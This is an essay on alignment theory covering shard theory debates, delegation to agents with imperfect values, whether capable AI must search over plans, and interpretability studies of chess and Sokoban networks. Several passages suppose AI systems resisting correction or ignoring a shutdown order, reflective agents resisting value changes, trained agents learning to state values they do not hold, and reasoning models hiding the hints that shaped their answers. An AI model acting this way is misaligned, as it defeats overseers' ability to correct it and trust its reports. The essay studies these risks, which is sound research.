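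Turner replied that his plan already included harder tasks. The AI would start by walking to a diamond, then move on to simulated chess and difficult mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. He didn't mind if it also came to value understanding the world. On the near misses, he asked why the AI would value only glitter, and not diamonds as well. He agreed that the intended value might fail to form properly and counted this among the main ways his plan could go wrong. But he thought fairly simple changes to training would plausibly fix it.

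He also expected an AI with several values to divide its resources among them when it reflected. One kind of comet might be better for making staples and another for making diamonds, so dividing the comets by use could serve both values better. This works if diamonds and glitter are separate values and each has enough influence on the AI's decisions to get a share. It fails if the AI has a single value that treats glitter as a kind of diamond, because the AI would then make whichever glittering material takes the fewest resources, as with silicon carbide in the example with total weight. Soares and Turner disagreed about whether training would produce separate values or a single one, and neither offered evidence.

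One commenter doubted that the AI's values would have equal influence in the bargaining between them. The ones most closely tied to its reflective thinking, such as doing science or gaining power, might take over, and the AI would then see the rest as quirks to work around. The commenter compared those to his own urge to eat ice cream on sight, which he didn't expect to keep among his considered values. Another commenter suggested making reflection part of training, by putting the AI in situations where it examines its own values and rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. But an AI might learn to state that conclusion without holding it. Someone else proposed training a million AIs in slightly different ways and learning from the ones that came closest to valuing diamonds, but admitted that the best-looking ones might just be better liars.

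Others argued over whether humans are a precedent. Evolution in effect selected humans for having descendants, but it gave them narrower desires, such as for sex and their children's safety. One commenter pointed out that people still have children despite having far more knowledge and power than their ancestors. Another replied that the number of children tends to fall as income and education rise, because contraception separates sex from reproduction and some people get pets instead. If each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, fewer than 2 percent remain after ten generations. The first commenter answered that birth rates aren't uniformly low in any country, and that some people choose large families even with every alternative available. So slightly wrong values don't guarantee total failure. But the human case is weak evidence of how often they would fail in an AI, since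 developers can choose its training tasks and it might rewrite itself in ways that people can't.

Soares and Turner also had different standards of success. The original problem is to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, and Soares would have counted an AI that makes a decent amount of diamond among many other projects as only modest progress. In December 2022, Turner added a note to his proposal saying that it isn't meant to produce a diamond maximizer, because he thinks an agent devoted to a single quantity would be extremely hard and unnatural to train. Turner's standard may be more relevant to human survival. People could live very well on a small share of a superintelligent AI's resources, provided that the share goes to people and not to something that the AI values in the same way but that takes fewer resources.

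### When are imperfect values good enough?

People often delegate to others with different aims. An investor may hire an adviser who charges more than she would like, because the adviser knows more than she does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models when this makes sense. A *principal* decides whether to let an agent choose for her. Whether she should depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to. She may be uncertain about all three.

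They first ask when she should be willing to hand over every possible decision. Write u for her utility function and v for the agent's, and suppose that she learns exactly what the agent believes and wants. She should be willing only if, for any two acts a and b,

if E[u(a)] > E[u(b)] by her lights, then E[v(a)] > E[v(b)] by the agent's,

where E is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each party thinks they are. In words, whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning about the agent, the agent must prefer it too. The theorem also runs the other way, so this agreement is enough. It assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the range of acts is wide enough.

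Almost-value-child fails this test as soon as he can choose a course that is too hard for him. But a child who orders a mocha for a father who wanted a latte fails it too. The theorem gives the condition under which the principal can hand over everything without ever expecting to lose by it. It doesn't establish how much she would lose if the agent failed the test, so it supports Shah's demand for care more than it supports a prediction of disaster.

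Limited delegation has much weaker requirements. In one example, Alice and Bob each receive a box at random and may open it or leave it closed. They have the same beliefs and values, but Alice's box is one of three, while Bob's is one of five, made up of the same three and two more. Alice's three boxes contain 2, 0 and a negative amount on average. She leaves the negative one closed, so she gets about 0.67 per box. Bob's two extra boxes contain 2.5 and 5 on average, so he gets 1.90 per box. Alice would gain by letting Bob choose for her even if he kept a fee of up to 1.23 per box, which would make his interests differ from hers. Herrmann and colleagues add that she could even gain by delegating to someone who tries to give her as little as possible, if his worst option is better for her than her own best option.

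Giving Bob more options can also be disastrous for Alice. Suppose he has access to a sixth box, which he likes to open for reasons of his own and which is worth −1,000 to Alice. If all six are equally likely, her average result falls to about −165, even though Bob's values still match hers on five of the six boxes. So the harm from a slight difference in values can be minor or catastrophic, depending on what the agent is able to do. The superintelligent AI in the argument for catastrophe is dangerous because it can do almost anything.

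In the model, both parties maximize expected utility, which Turner would say misdescribes an agent made of shards. Herrmann and colleagues accept that real networks may not fit the model, but they argue that if broad delegation is this demanding with a transparent, rational agent, it will be harder still with an opaque one. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem, because an agent that mostly follows learned habits might never consider the extreme options on which its values and ours differ most.

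A principal can also learn by delegating repeatedly and tracking the results. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm found the best policy this way. The method becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because a single bad decision may do too much harm. It can also mislead her if the agent's options expand, since almost-value-child would have had a perfect record until he could choose his own courses.

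*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) sets a standard for the risk that remains after developers have taken precautions. The risk must be limited, and developers must be able to justify it and revise their assessment of it later. Using every available safety measure is not enough. Restricting what an AI can do helps limit the risk, whatever its values are. But a revised assessment is useful only if people can act on it, and Turner expects a reflective agent to resist changes to its values. If those values are slightly wrong, people may discover the mistake too late to correct it.

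## Does solving new, long problems require a search over evaluated plans?

The more plans an agent evaluates, the more likely it is to find one on which its values are wrong or differ harmfully from ours. An agent that could act well on learned habits alone would seldom find such plans. Turner's critics doubt that habits are enough for the problems people would want a superintelligent AI to solve, which are new and take many steps. They often say that capable agents must search, but this can mean any of four things:

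1. A capable agent needs a world model, because it has to predict what its actions will lead to.
2. It needs to compare alternatives and not just act on its first idea.
3. It needs a score to compare them by.
4. It needs to maximize that score over a very large set of plans.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. A driver with a good map and only one road home has a world model but no routes to compare. A traveler who fears spiders can compare hotels without scoring them, by crossing out the ones with spiders and booking the first one left. A shopper who scores three laptops and buys the best is maximizing, but with so few options the optimizer's curse is mild. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim about very large sets of options.

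A commenter took Turner to be telling developers not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans, and objected that somebody still has to find a safe way to get the benefits of planning. Turner replied that he didn't think developers could avoid planning or needed to, and his own pseudocode predicts consequences, compares plans and scores them. Charles Foster agreed that an agent's decisions must be highly optimized to achieve very good outcomes, but thought it might achieve them without scoring nearly every plan and taking the best. It could explore a tree of options with learned rules of thumb, or it could be a language model that reasons in words and reminds itself of its principles.

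### When old habits fail

In a comment under *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Thane Ruthenis imagines value-child in a setting that his habits don't fit. A pandemic closes his school, and he goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him. He used to walk away from friends who talked about games, but now he is tempted by cakes, the sound of the ocean, and the option of watching recorded lectures tomorrow. If he had to wait for experience to form new shards, he might get nothing done for weeks. Instead, he can turn his shard for working hard into an explicit goal on the first day, use his world model to predict what will distract him, and make a rule against each distraction.

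Ruthenis gave a second example in the discussion that followed. A man who hates spiders bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. He never pictures the night in detail, so he doesn't think of spiders and his aversion isn't triggered. He wakes up with a spider on his nose. If he had known that "no spiders" was one of his values, he could have checked the plan against it and worked out that an abandoned house probably has spiders.

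Another participant replied that shards still control behavior in both stories. Some learned influence had to make value-child adopt his goal and keep it in mind. A man with a rule to check for spiders but no aversion to them would notice that the plan involved spiders and carry on with it. On this view, the brain plans by repeatedly running the same learned circuits instead of a separate planner, with each output becoming the next input, much as a language model writes a long text one word at a time.

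Ruthenis thought that planning is a distinct skill, an idea he develops in *Value Formation*. He describes a general-purpose search (GPS) that takes some features of the world model and a desired value for each, then looks for actions that would bring the features as close as possible to those values. The same procedure could serve any goal, but it works only as well as the world model predicts. In *I don’t think the GPS “searches over all relevant plans”*, Turner objected to building this kind of minimization into the theory and said it made him extremely nervous. Ruthenis answered that the minimization wasn't central, because his first version of the idea didn't include it.

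Value-child can have an explicit goal without maximizing anything. Ruthenis allowed that an agent might conclude, if it notices what one of its shards is for, that more is always better or that a certain amount is enough. Value-child could aim to finish his lessons by four o'clock and stop planning once he has a schedule that works. The island example therefore supports the claims about world models and comparing alternatives, but not the claim about very large sets.

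Ruthenis predicted that a maturing agent will combine its explicit values into one utility function, because consistent decisions require consistent preferences. The result may surprise anyone who knew the original shards. A kind person who wants to avoid killing, cheer people up and be a good friend might combine these values into utilitarianism and become a well-meaning extremist. An AI might similarly decide that its wish to keep humans around was part of a more abstract purpose that doesn't need humans.

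The other participant asked how many kind children end up like this, and guessed that it was rare even among philosophers. The participant added that many adopt an ideology in name but still make nearly all their decisions based on their old values, and that someone who values time with his family wouldn't serve that value by spending several years writing down an exact ranking of possible family lives. Ruthenis answered that most people don't take their conclusions seriously, but that a superintelligence would, and would find the ranking easy to write. Neither had evidence about AI systems, and human examples can't settle what a much more capable mind would do. But a single utility function wouldn't by itself require an exhaustive search, since an agent can have perfectly consistent preferences and still consider only three plans.

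### Too many situations to memorize

Ruthenis also argued from training. In the discussion of *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (a wrapper-mind is one in which a single fixed goal directs everything else), he imagined an environment so varied that no agent could store a suitable habit for every situation. The agent would have to form new habits as it worked, so he argued that training would build a habit generator into it and push that generator to serve whatever the training rewarded. The generator would also need to be able to suppress old habits that no longer worked.

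The argument about memory is hard to dispute. If each of 20 features of a situation can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ situations, and no network can store a separate habit for each. A network can generalize from the situations it was trained on, but at some point it must work out what to do at *run time*, while it is solving the problem.

The critics in that discussion disputed the rest. One suggested that shards could call on the generator when they needed it, store the new habits and then carry on. A habit such as "in a strange place, think about how to get back to a familiar one" could trigger the generator. Another pointed out that an agent can aim to win the present game of Go without representing the reward function that trained it, and that this aim takes less space to represent. The critics also noted that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people's planning doesn't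 always serve that end. Ruthenis answered that training wouldn't favor a generator that works against the reward, so the generator should at least start out roughly aligned with the reward. He agreed that it would probably end up serving something merely correlated with the reward. His argument makes run-time planning likely in a capable agent, but it doesn't show what goal the planning serves or how many plans the agent considers.

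### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, gives useful names to the two ways of producing a good answer. *Direct optimization* works on the problem at hand, by comparing possible solutions until it finds a good one. *Amortized optimization* uses past problems to train a function that goes straight from a problem to an answer. If c is the problem, x a possible solution and u the score, they look like this:

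- Direct: choose the x that maximizes u(x, c).
- Amortized: output x = f(c), where training has fitted f to many earlier problems.

A satellite navigation system optimizes directly by comparing routes, while a taxi driver who has made similar trips thousands of times knows where to turn without comparing them. The driver's method is quick once learned, but it may fail in a city he has never seen. The navigation system can handle any city it has a map of, and more computing time can improve its answer, but it has to compare routes again for every trip.

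One of Turner's commenters argued that direct optimization is sometimes unavoidable. An AI can learn to produce good answers by copying people who already can, or by practicing until its habits improve. If it can do neither, it also has no true reward to learn from, so it must plan with its world model and optimize against a learned estimate of what is good. Building the first city on Mars might be an example, since there are no experts to copy and nobody can try a thousand times.

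This is the best argument for expecting search in the cases where it would be most dangerous, because an AI that can't practice a task also can't find out where its evaluation is wrong. But the Mars project has many parts that aren't new. An AI could learn to weld, grow food and schedule deliveries on Earth, and practice the rest in simulation. It would then need to search only over ways of combining familiar parts. The amount of direct optimization a new problem requires therefore depends on how much of the problem is new.

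The commenter wasn't greatly alarmed, because Go programs optimize directly and still do what their makers want. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, and the argument for direct optimization was about problems with no exact reward, so the example gives little reassurance. For those problems, the commenter compared exploiting a learned reward to *overfitting*, in which a model fits chance features of its training data. Statisticians have remedies for overfitting, and an AI that knew how uncertain its reward estimate was could limit how far it strayed from the true reward. Like Smith and Winkler's correction, this remedy depends on the AI knowing the size of its errors, which is hardest when the problem is new.

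### Would a maximizer win?

Wei Dai gave a different reason to expect search. He compared an AI that uses argmax (choosing the option it rates highest), or at least tries to approximate it, with an AI that does neither. If both started with equal abilities and resources, he expected the second to lose a fair contest, such as economic competition. He therefore hoped alignment wouldn't require giving up argmax.

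Turner thought this was backwards, because argmax wastes effort on guarding the agent's own judgment. He thought a wiser agent would rule out large parts of the space of plans and spend its time elsewhere. He said that he compares at most three plans himself, and that most of the thinking happens earlier, in the habits and quick judgments that suggest what to think about next. He asked Dai how many plans he considers before going to the store.

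Dai asked whether Turner wasn't still taking the argmax of the plans he hadn't ruled out. Turner considered that a misleading description of how people think, but said his main target was argmax over the whole space of plans, which narrows the dispute a great deal. His reply is convincing against exhaustive search, which no real competitor could carry out anyway. It doesn't show that an agent comparing three plans would keep up with one that compares 3,000 well-chosen ones.

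Rohin Shah is right that a short list of plans isn't automatically safe, because the three plans that come to mind have already been strongly selected. Cutting a million possible plans down to three takes about 18 halvings, while choosing one of the three takes fewer than two, so most of the selection may happen before the agent consciously evaluates anything. But the two stages may have different errors, so a short list fails in a different way from a long search. If past experience shaped the agent's suggestions, they will tend to contain mistakes that were rewarded in the past, and only the final comparison selects directly for mistakes in the agent's present evaluation.

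The AI industry has so far competed mostly on learned ability. Quintin Pope told Filan in 2023 that a pure, explicit search procedure, the alternative to deep learning, basically didn't exist, and that nobody was close to making one do anything useful. This supports Turner's case against a hypothetical system that only searches. It is less relevant to systems that combine learning and search, as the best Go programs do.

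### Does a softer rule help?

Another participant told Dai that argmax was useless outside toy problems. Predictions about the real world become less certain further into the future, so an agent that picks the top estimate of a distant outcome is mostly picking noise. The participant expected useful AI to use something closer to *softmax*, which picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's score and T sets the amount of randomness. If T is 1 and two options score 10 and 12, the agent picks the lower-scoring one about 12 percent of the time, while argmax would never pick it.

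Dai asked which of the usual arguments for danger would fail if softmax replaced argmax. Suppose an AI with a flawed utility function expects 20 more points of utility from ignoring a shutdown order than from obeying it. An AI choosing by softmax would obey about once in 500 million tries.

The other participant answered that Dai's example assumes the designers have already failed. The participant also claimed that small flaws in an agent's utility function stop mattering over a long planning horizon, whereas standard arguments hold that a long horizon magnifies them into disasters. The participant reasoned that distant outcomes are so uncertain that agents with quite different goals will all end up seeking *empowerment*, the ability to influence what happens later. Dai read the longer explanation and still didn't see why the argument wouldn't work with softmax.

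Dai had the stronger argument. Softmax, like sampling from plausible plans, protects somewhat against modest errors but hardly at all against a fooling plan that scores far above the rest. The claim about empowerment is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that gathers influence whatever its goal may take that influence from people, and once it has enough, its flawed goal will matter again.

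### Games with the search switched off

Board games allow a direct test, because researchers can remove a program's search and leave the rest. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) did this with the Go program AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. Its network looks at a position and gives two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. At run time, a search program uses these to explore a tree of possible continuations. At each step down the tree it picks the move with the highest value of

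Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average estimate for positions reached through that move so far, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c is a constant. The formula favors moves that have turned out well, and also moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried. In serious play, the program then makes the move it tried most often.

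AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move, and 3,055 when its network simply played its most probable move. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. It was still strong, rated only about 90 points below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion.

This is good evidence that comparing continuations can add a lot to a trained network. It is also evidence that search doesn't have to cover a very large share of the options. During training, AlphaGo Zero used its network to guide 1,600 simulations per move, too few to try even all 129,960 ways of placing the first two stones in a game of Go.

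In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to play chess without searching. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in 10 million human games, with at most 50 milliseconds per estimate. They trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, on about 15 billion of these estimates. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

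It did less well against other programs. The table shows its rating in a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues organized among programs, along with the Go results. Ratings from different games aren't comparable.

| Game | Player | Search at run time | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo Zero's network | None | 3,055 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | Five seconds per move | 5,185 |
| Chess | AlphaZero's move network | None | 1,620 |
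| Chess | AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2,502 |
| Chess | Largest transformer | None beyond the next move | 2,299 |
| Chess | Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per evaluation | 2,706 |

AlphaZero is the successor to AlphaGo Zero and plays several games. The transformer beat AlphaZero's network without search but lost to AlphaZero with search, so better training made up for much, though not all, of the missing search.

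The transformer plays "without search" only in the sense that it doesn't explicitly consider the replies to its moves. It still compares the legal moves, typically a few dozen, using a learned estimate of the chance of winning after each, and plays the move with the highest estimate. Its training data also came from search by Stockfish, which would have needed about 24 years to produce it on a single processor. AlphaGo Zero's network likewise learned by imitating the moves its own search preferred. Removing the search program also doesn't rule out some looking ahead within a network's layers, which researchers have to test for separately.

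The transformer could also fail to finish a game when several moves all seemed certain to win, because it would switch between them from one turn to the next. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the top moves in such positions. Winning requires some consistency from one move to the next, which an agent that scores each move separately can lack.

### Paying in training or at run time

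In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search. He trained many AlphaZero-style players of Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, on small boards with different amounts of computation. He had them play with searches of different sizes. For a given playing strength, ten times more computation in training allowed about 15 times less during play. This trade-off continued until the search consisted of a single evaluation.

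So an agent that searches more doesn't necessarily beat one that has learned more. For a task that comes up a million times a day, it makes sense to train more and search less. But Jones's players faced the same game throughout, and a developer can't train on a problem that comes up only once. Dai's competitive pressure should therefore be weak for familiar tasks and strongest for unusual, high-stakes problems.

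In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues studied what planning contributes to MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own world model instead of being given the rules. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, movement of simulated bodies, the block-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. By changing where MuZero planned, they could separate the effects of planning on what it learned, the experience it gathered and its final decisions.

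Planning helped most during training, where it produced better targets to learn from and more useful experience. Shallow searches did about as well as complicated ones except on the tasks that needed the most reasoning. Planning alone wasn't enough for the system to generalize well to new situations. A planner in an unfamiliar place, such as value-child's island, needs predictions and evaluations that still work there. If they don't, searching harder may make its decisions worse.

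Language models can also play with and without search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a model on written records of chess, Hex, Connect Four and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. The model could work out the position after a move, list good moves and estimate their value, so it supplied both the world model and the score. In external planning, a separate program used these outputs to search a tree of moves without consulting a game engine. In internal planning, the model learned to write out a search tree as text and then choose a move. Both played better than the model did when it answered at once. With external planning, the model reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions than ordinary engines do, closer to the number a human grandmaster considers.

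These experiments are strong evidence that comparing scored alternatives improves play, especially in the hardest positions. They give little support to the claim about very large sets, since good learned suggestions let a program search narrowly. Search is also better suited to board games than to most problems, because the rules are exact, the result is clear, and a mistaken evaluation in training can lose only a game.

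### What a general agent must know

Of the four claims, only the one about world models is supported by a proof. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals that can require a sequence of up to n steps. The paper assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent and larger for a worse one. It proves that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can use them to recover the probability of each transition in the environment.

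The method is like offering someone bets. If a diamond press cracks the stone 30 percent of the time, the agent can be given a choice between two goals for 100 runs, getting at most k cracked stones or getting more than k. Its first action shows which goal it chose. An agent that always picks the likelier goal will choose "more than k" when k is 29 or lower and "at most k" when k is 30 or higher. The switch shows that it acts as if the probability of a crack were about 0.3.

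If p is the true probability, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent with p = 0.3, this is about 0.065 when n = 100 and about 0.0065 when n = 10,000. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues also show that the result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step, since their choices needn't reveal the transition probabilities.

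The theorem is about what can be recovered from an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every state would pass the test, and the method would recover the whole environment from it. But using the table isn't search, because looking up an entry involves no prediction or comparison of plans. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a general agent needs a world model, at least in the sense that the information can be recovered, and leaves the other three claims open.

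Ruthenis's good argument about memory applies here too, because no real agent has room for such a table, so it has to compute its answers. But it could compute them by applying general rules, recalling a similar case or working through a fixed procedure, instead of scoring a large number of plans.

### Does long reasoning count as search?

Most leading language models in 2026 can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This helps partly because it lets them do more steps in sequence. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each *token*, a word or piece of a word. If it has 100 layers and must answer with its first token, it can do only 100 layers of computation in sequence. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, it can do up to 100,000, because it can read each token when producing the next.

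Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain step-by-step problems of growing length if it has to answer at once, but can if it may write down enough intermediate steps. One of their tests was to combine a long list of permutations, which is like following a ball under five cups through hundreds of swaps. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time, which is easy. Reasoning of this kind can solve a long problem without searching over plans, because the model never considers alternatives or scores them.

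Reasoning about harder problems often looks like search. A model may try one approach to a proof, reach a contradiction, then go back and try another. It may list three designs and give reasons for choosing the second. If the model rates how promising each alternative is, it is comparing them by a kind of score. But it compares only a small number. If exploring an approach takes 500 tokens, a 50,000-token chain of thought has room for at most 100. Like Turner's three research projects, those approaches come from a trained process that has already done most of the selecting.

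The development of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, shows that a model can learn such behavior without a search program. DeepSeek (2025) trained an early version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and proper formatting. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and it began to re-examine its steps. DeepSeek also tried to add a tree search like AlphaZero's and reported that this didn't work well at scale. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and it was hard to train a network to judge half-finished reasoning.

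A developer can also compare more answers from outside the model. When DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero many times on each problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose to 86.7 percent. Answers were chosen by number of votes, so a wrong answer could win only if the model gave it often. If a learned grader picked the best answer instead, the method would be an argmax over samples, and drawing more samples would strengthen the optimizer's curse.

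The written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. A model could therefore compare options without writing them down, or describe a comparison that had no effect on its choice.

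## Do trained neural networks search over plans internally?

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of how it decides, so some researchers study the activity inside trained networks instead. Their most detailed results come from small game-playing networks that nobody programmed to search. The researchers use two methods. *Probing* means training a simple program to predict something, such as a move the network will make later, from the network's internal activity. If the program predicts well, the activity contains that information, though the network may not use it. *Intervention* tests whether the network uses the information by changing the activity and checking whether the network's behavior changes.

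In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Finding a stored future move is therefore not enough to show that a network searches. Researchers also have to look for alternatives to that move, a score for each option and a choice based on the scores.

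### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that combines a trained network with a search program, as AlphaZero does. They examined only the network that proposes moves, without the search program. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so researchers can look for information about a move on the square where the piece would land.

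In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect its decision to move the knight, even though the rook won't reach h4 until White's next turn. To test this, they altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. They then copied the activity for a single square from that run into a run on the original position.

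They repeated this on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. The rook move in the example is the third move, counting both players' moves. Replacing the tenth layer's activity on the third move's landing square made the network much less likely to choose the right first move, with an average effect large enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Doing the same to the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, would have lowered it to 37 percent.

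Two other results agree with this one. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues also found an *attention head*, a component that carries information between squares, that often passes information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, cutting this single connection would have lowered a probability of 50 percent to below 18 percent.

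This is strong evidence that the network works out some of its later moves before it plays. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play chess without search is similar, so it may also look ahead internally. But Jenner and colleagues tested only whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, not whether it compares different lines. They also chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and the network had learned by imitating the results of an earlier network's search. The experiment supports the critics' claim that training can produce foresight, but it doesn't show that the network computes an argmax over plans.

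In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined whether the same network considers alternative lines of play. Probes detected weak traces of moves as late as the seventh. Cruz then collected 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good lines. As expected, disturbing the activity for the first move of one line made the network favor the other. Disturbing the activity for the third move of one line often had the same effect, so the choice of first move seems to depend on what would happen later in both lines. This comes close to comparing two plans, but Cruz did not identify a score for either line and could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

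### Good moves that the network drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) that Leela's network can also find the right move by looking ahead and then play another one. They applied the network's output stage to its activity after each layer to see which move it would have chosen had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the network had the solution at some earlier layer but not in its final output. Its look-ahead still worked in these positions, where a probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved.

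Most of the dropped solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually preferred a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they changed activity in a late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles of all kinds, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved.

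The network has a second output that estimates who will win. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0 percent of the dropped puzzles, this estimate was better after the right move than after the move the network had chosen. So in those cases, the network didn't choose the move that led to its best estimate. It may not have had those estimates when it chose, since computing them takes a separate run on each new position.

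This is evidence against the network internally choosing whichever move its own evaluation rates highest, and it fits Turner's account of decisions as the result of many learned influences. The decisions themselves are less reassuring, because the habit prevailed and the move was worse. The training signal was not at fault, since it would have put an average of 93.1 percent of its weight on the right move if these positions had come up in training. The network carried a habit from ordinary positions into unusual ones where it did harm, which is the kind of error that worries Shah.

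### How a Sokoban player builds a plan

The puzzle game Sokoban provides better evidence that a network can form and revise plans. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, that plays the game very well. The most studied version has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its activity over to the next move. It learns by trial and error, without a search program or a built-in world model.

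Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that a model-free agent plans. It must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions.

To test the first condition, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's activity to predict two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever. The simplest probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each, and probes that used the board instead of the network's activity did far worse. The probes trained on the network's activity were therefore reading its plans, not solving the levels themselves. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, they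 usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The evidence for the second condition comes mostly from watching these arrows change. In some levels, the arrows first trace a direct but impossible route and then change to a longer one. In others, they switch a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues also kept the player still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels. During the wait, the arrows became better predictions of the player's later actions, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

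For the third condition, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first step pointed towards the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights.

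| Change to the network's plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Redirecting the player worked nearly every time. Redirecting a box worked less often, but still much more often than the random changes did. This is good evidence that the network acts on the plans the probes detect.

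Taufeeque and colleagues tested a DRC on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. When they changed a box's planned direction, the network followed the new direction 49.3 percent of the time on average. The figure was 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually made a better plan and followed it.

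They also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, even though each step carries a small penalty. The plan improved about 60 percent faster during these detours than at comparable times. When they made the player wait for six steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early detours disappeared. The network seems to have learned to delay when its plan isn't ready.

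### From the first marks to a finished route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC makes its plans. The network's activity includes many *channels*, each of which is a map of the board with one number per square. In some channels, a high number means that a box on that square will go in a particular direction, such as right. Suppose that a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network does roughly the following:

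1. It detects the box and the target and marks a few squares next to each as possible steps.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. It favors going straight and turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. It puts negative numbers at walls and other obstacles, which stops a route from passing through them.
4. If a route leads to an obstacle, the negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps. Another route can then take its place.
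5. Where two routes would send the box in different directions, each direction suppresses the other. The slightly stronger one soon wins.
6. The network reads off the player's next action from the plan.

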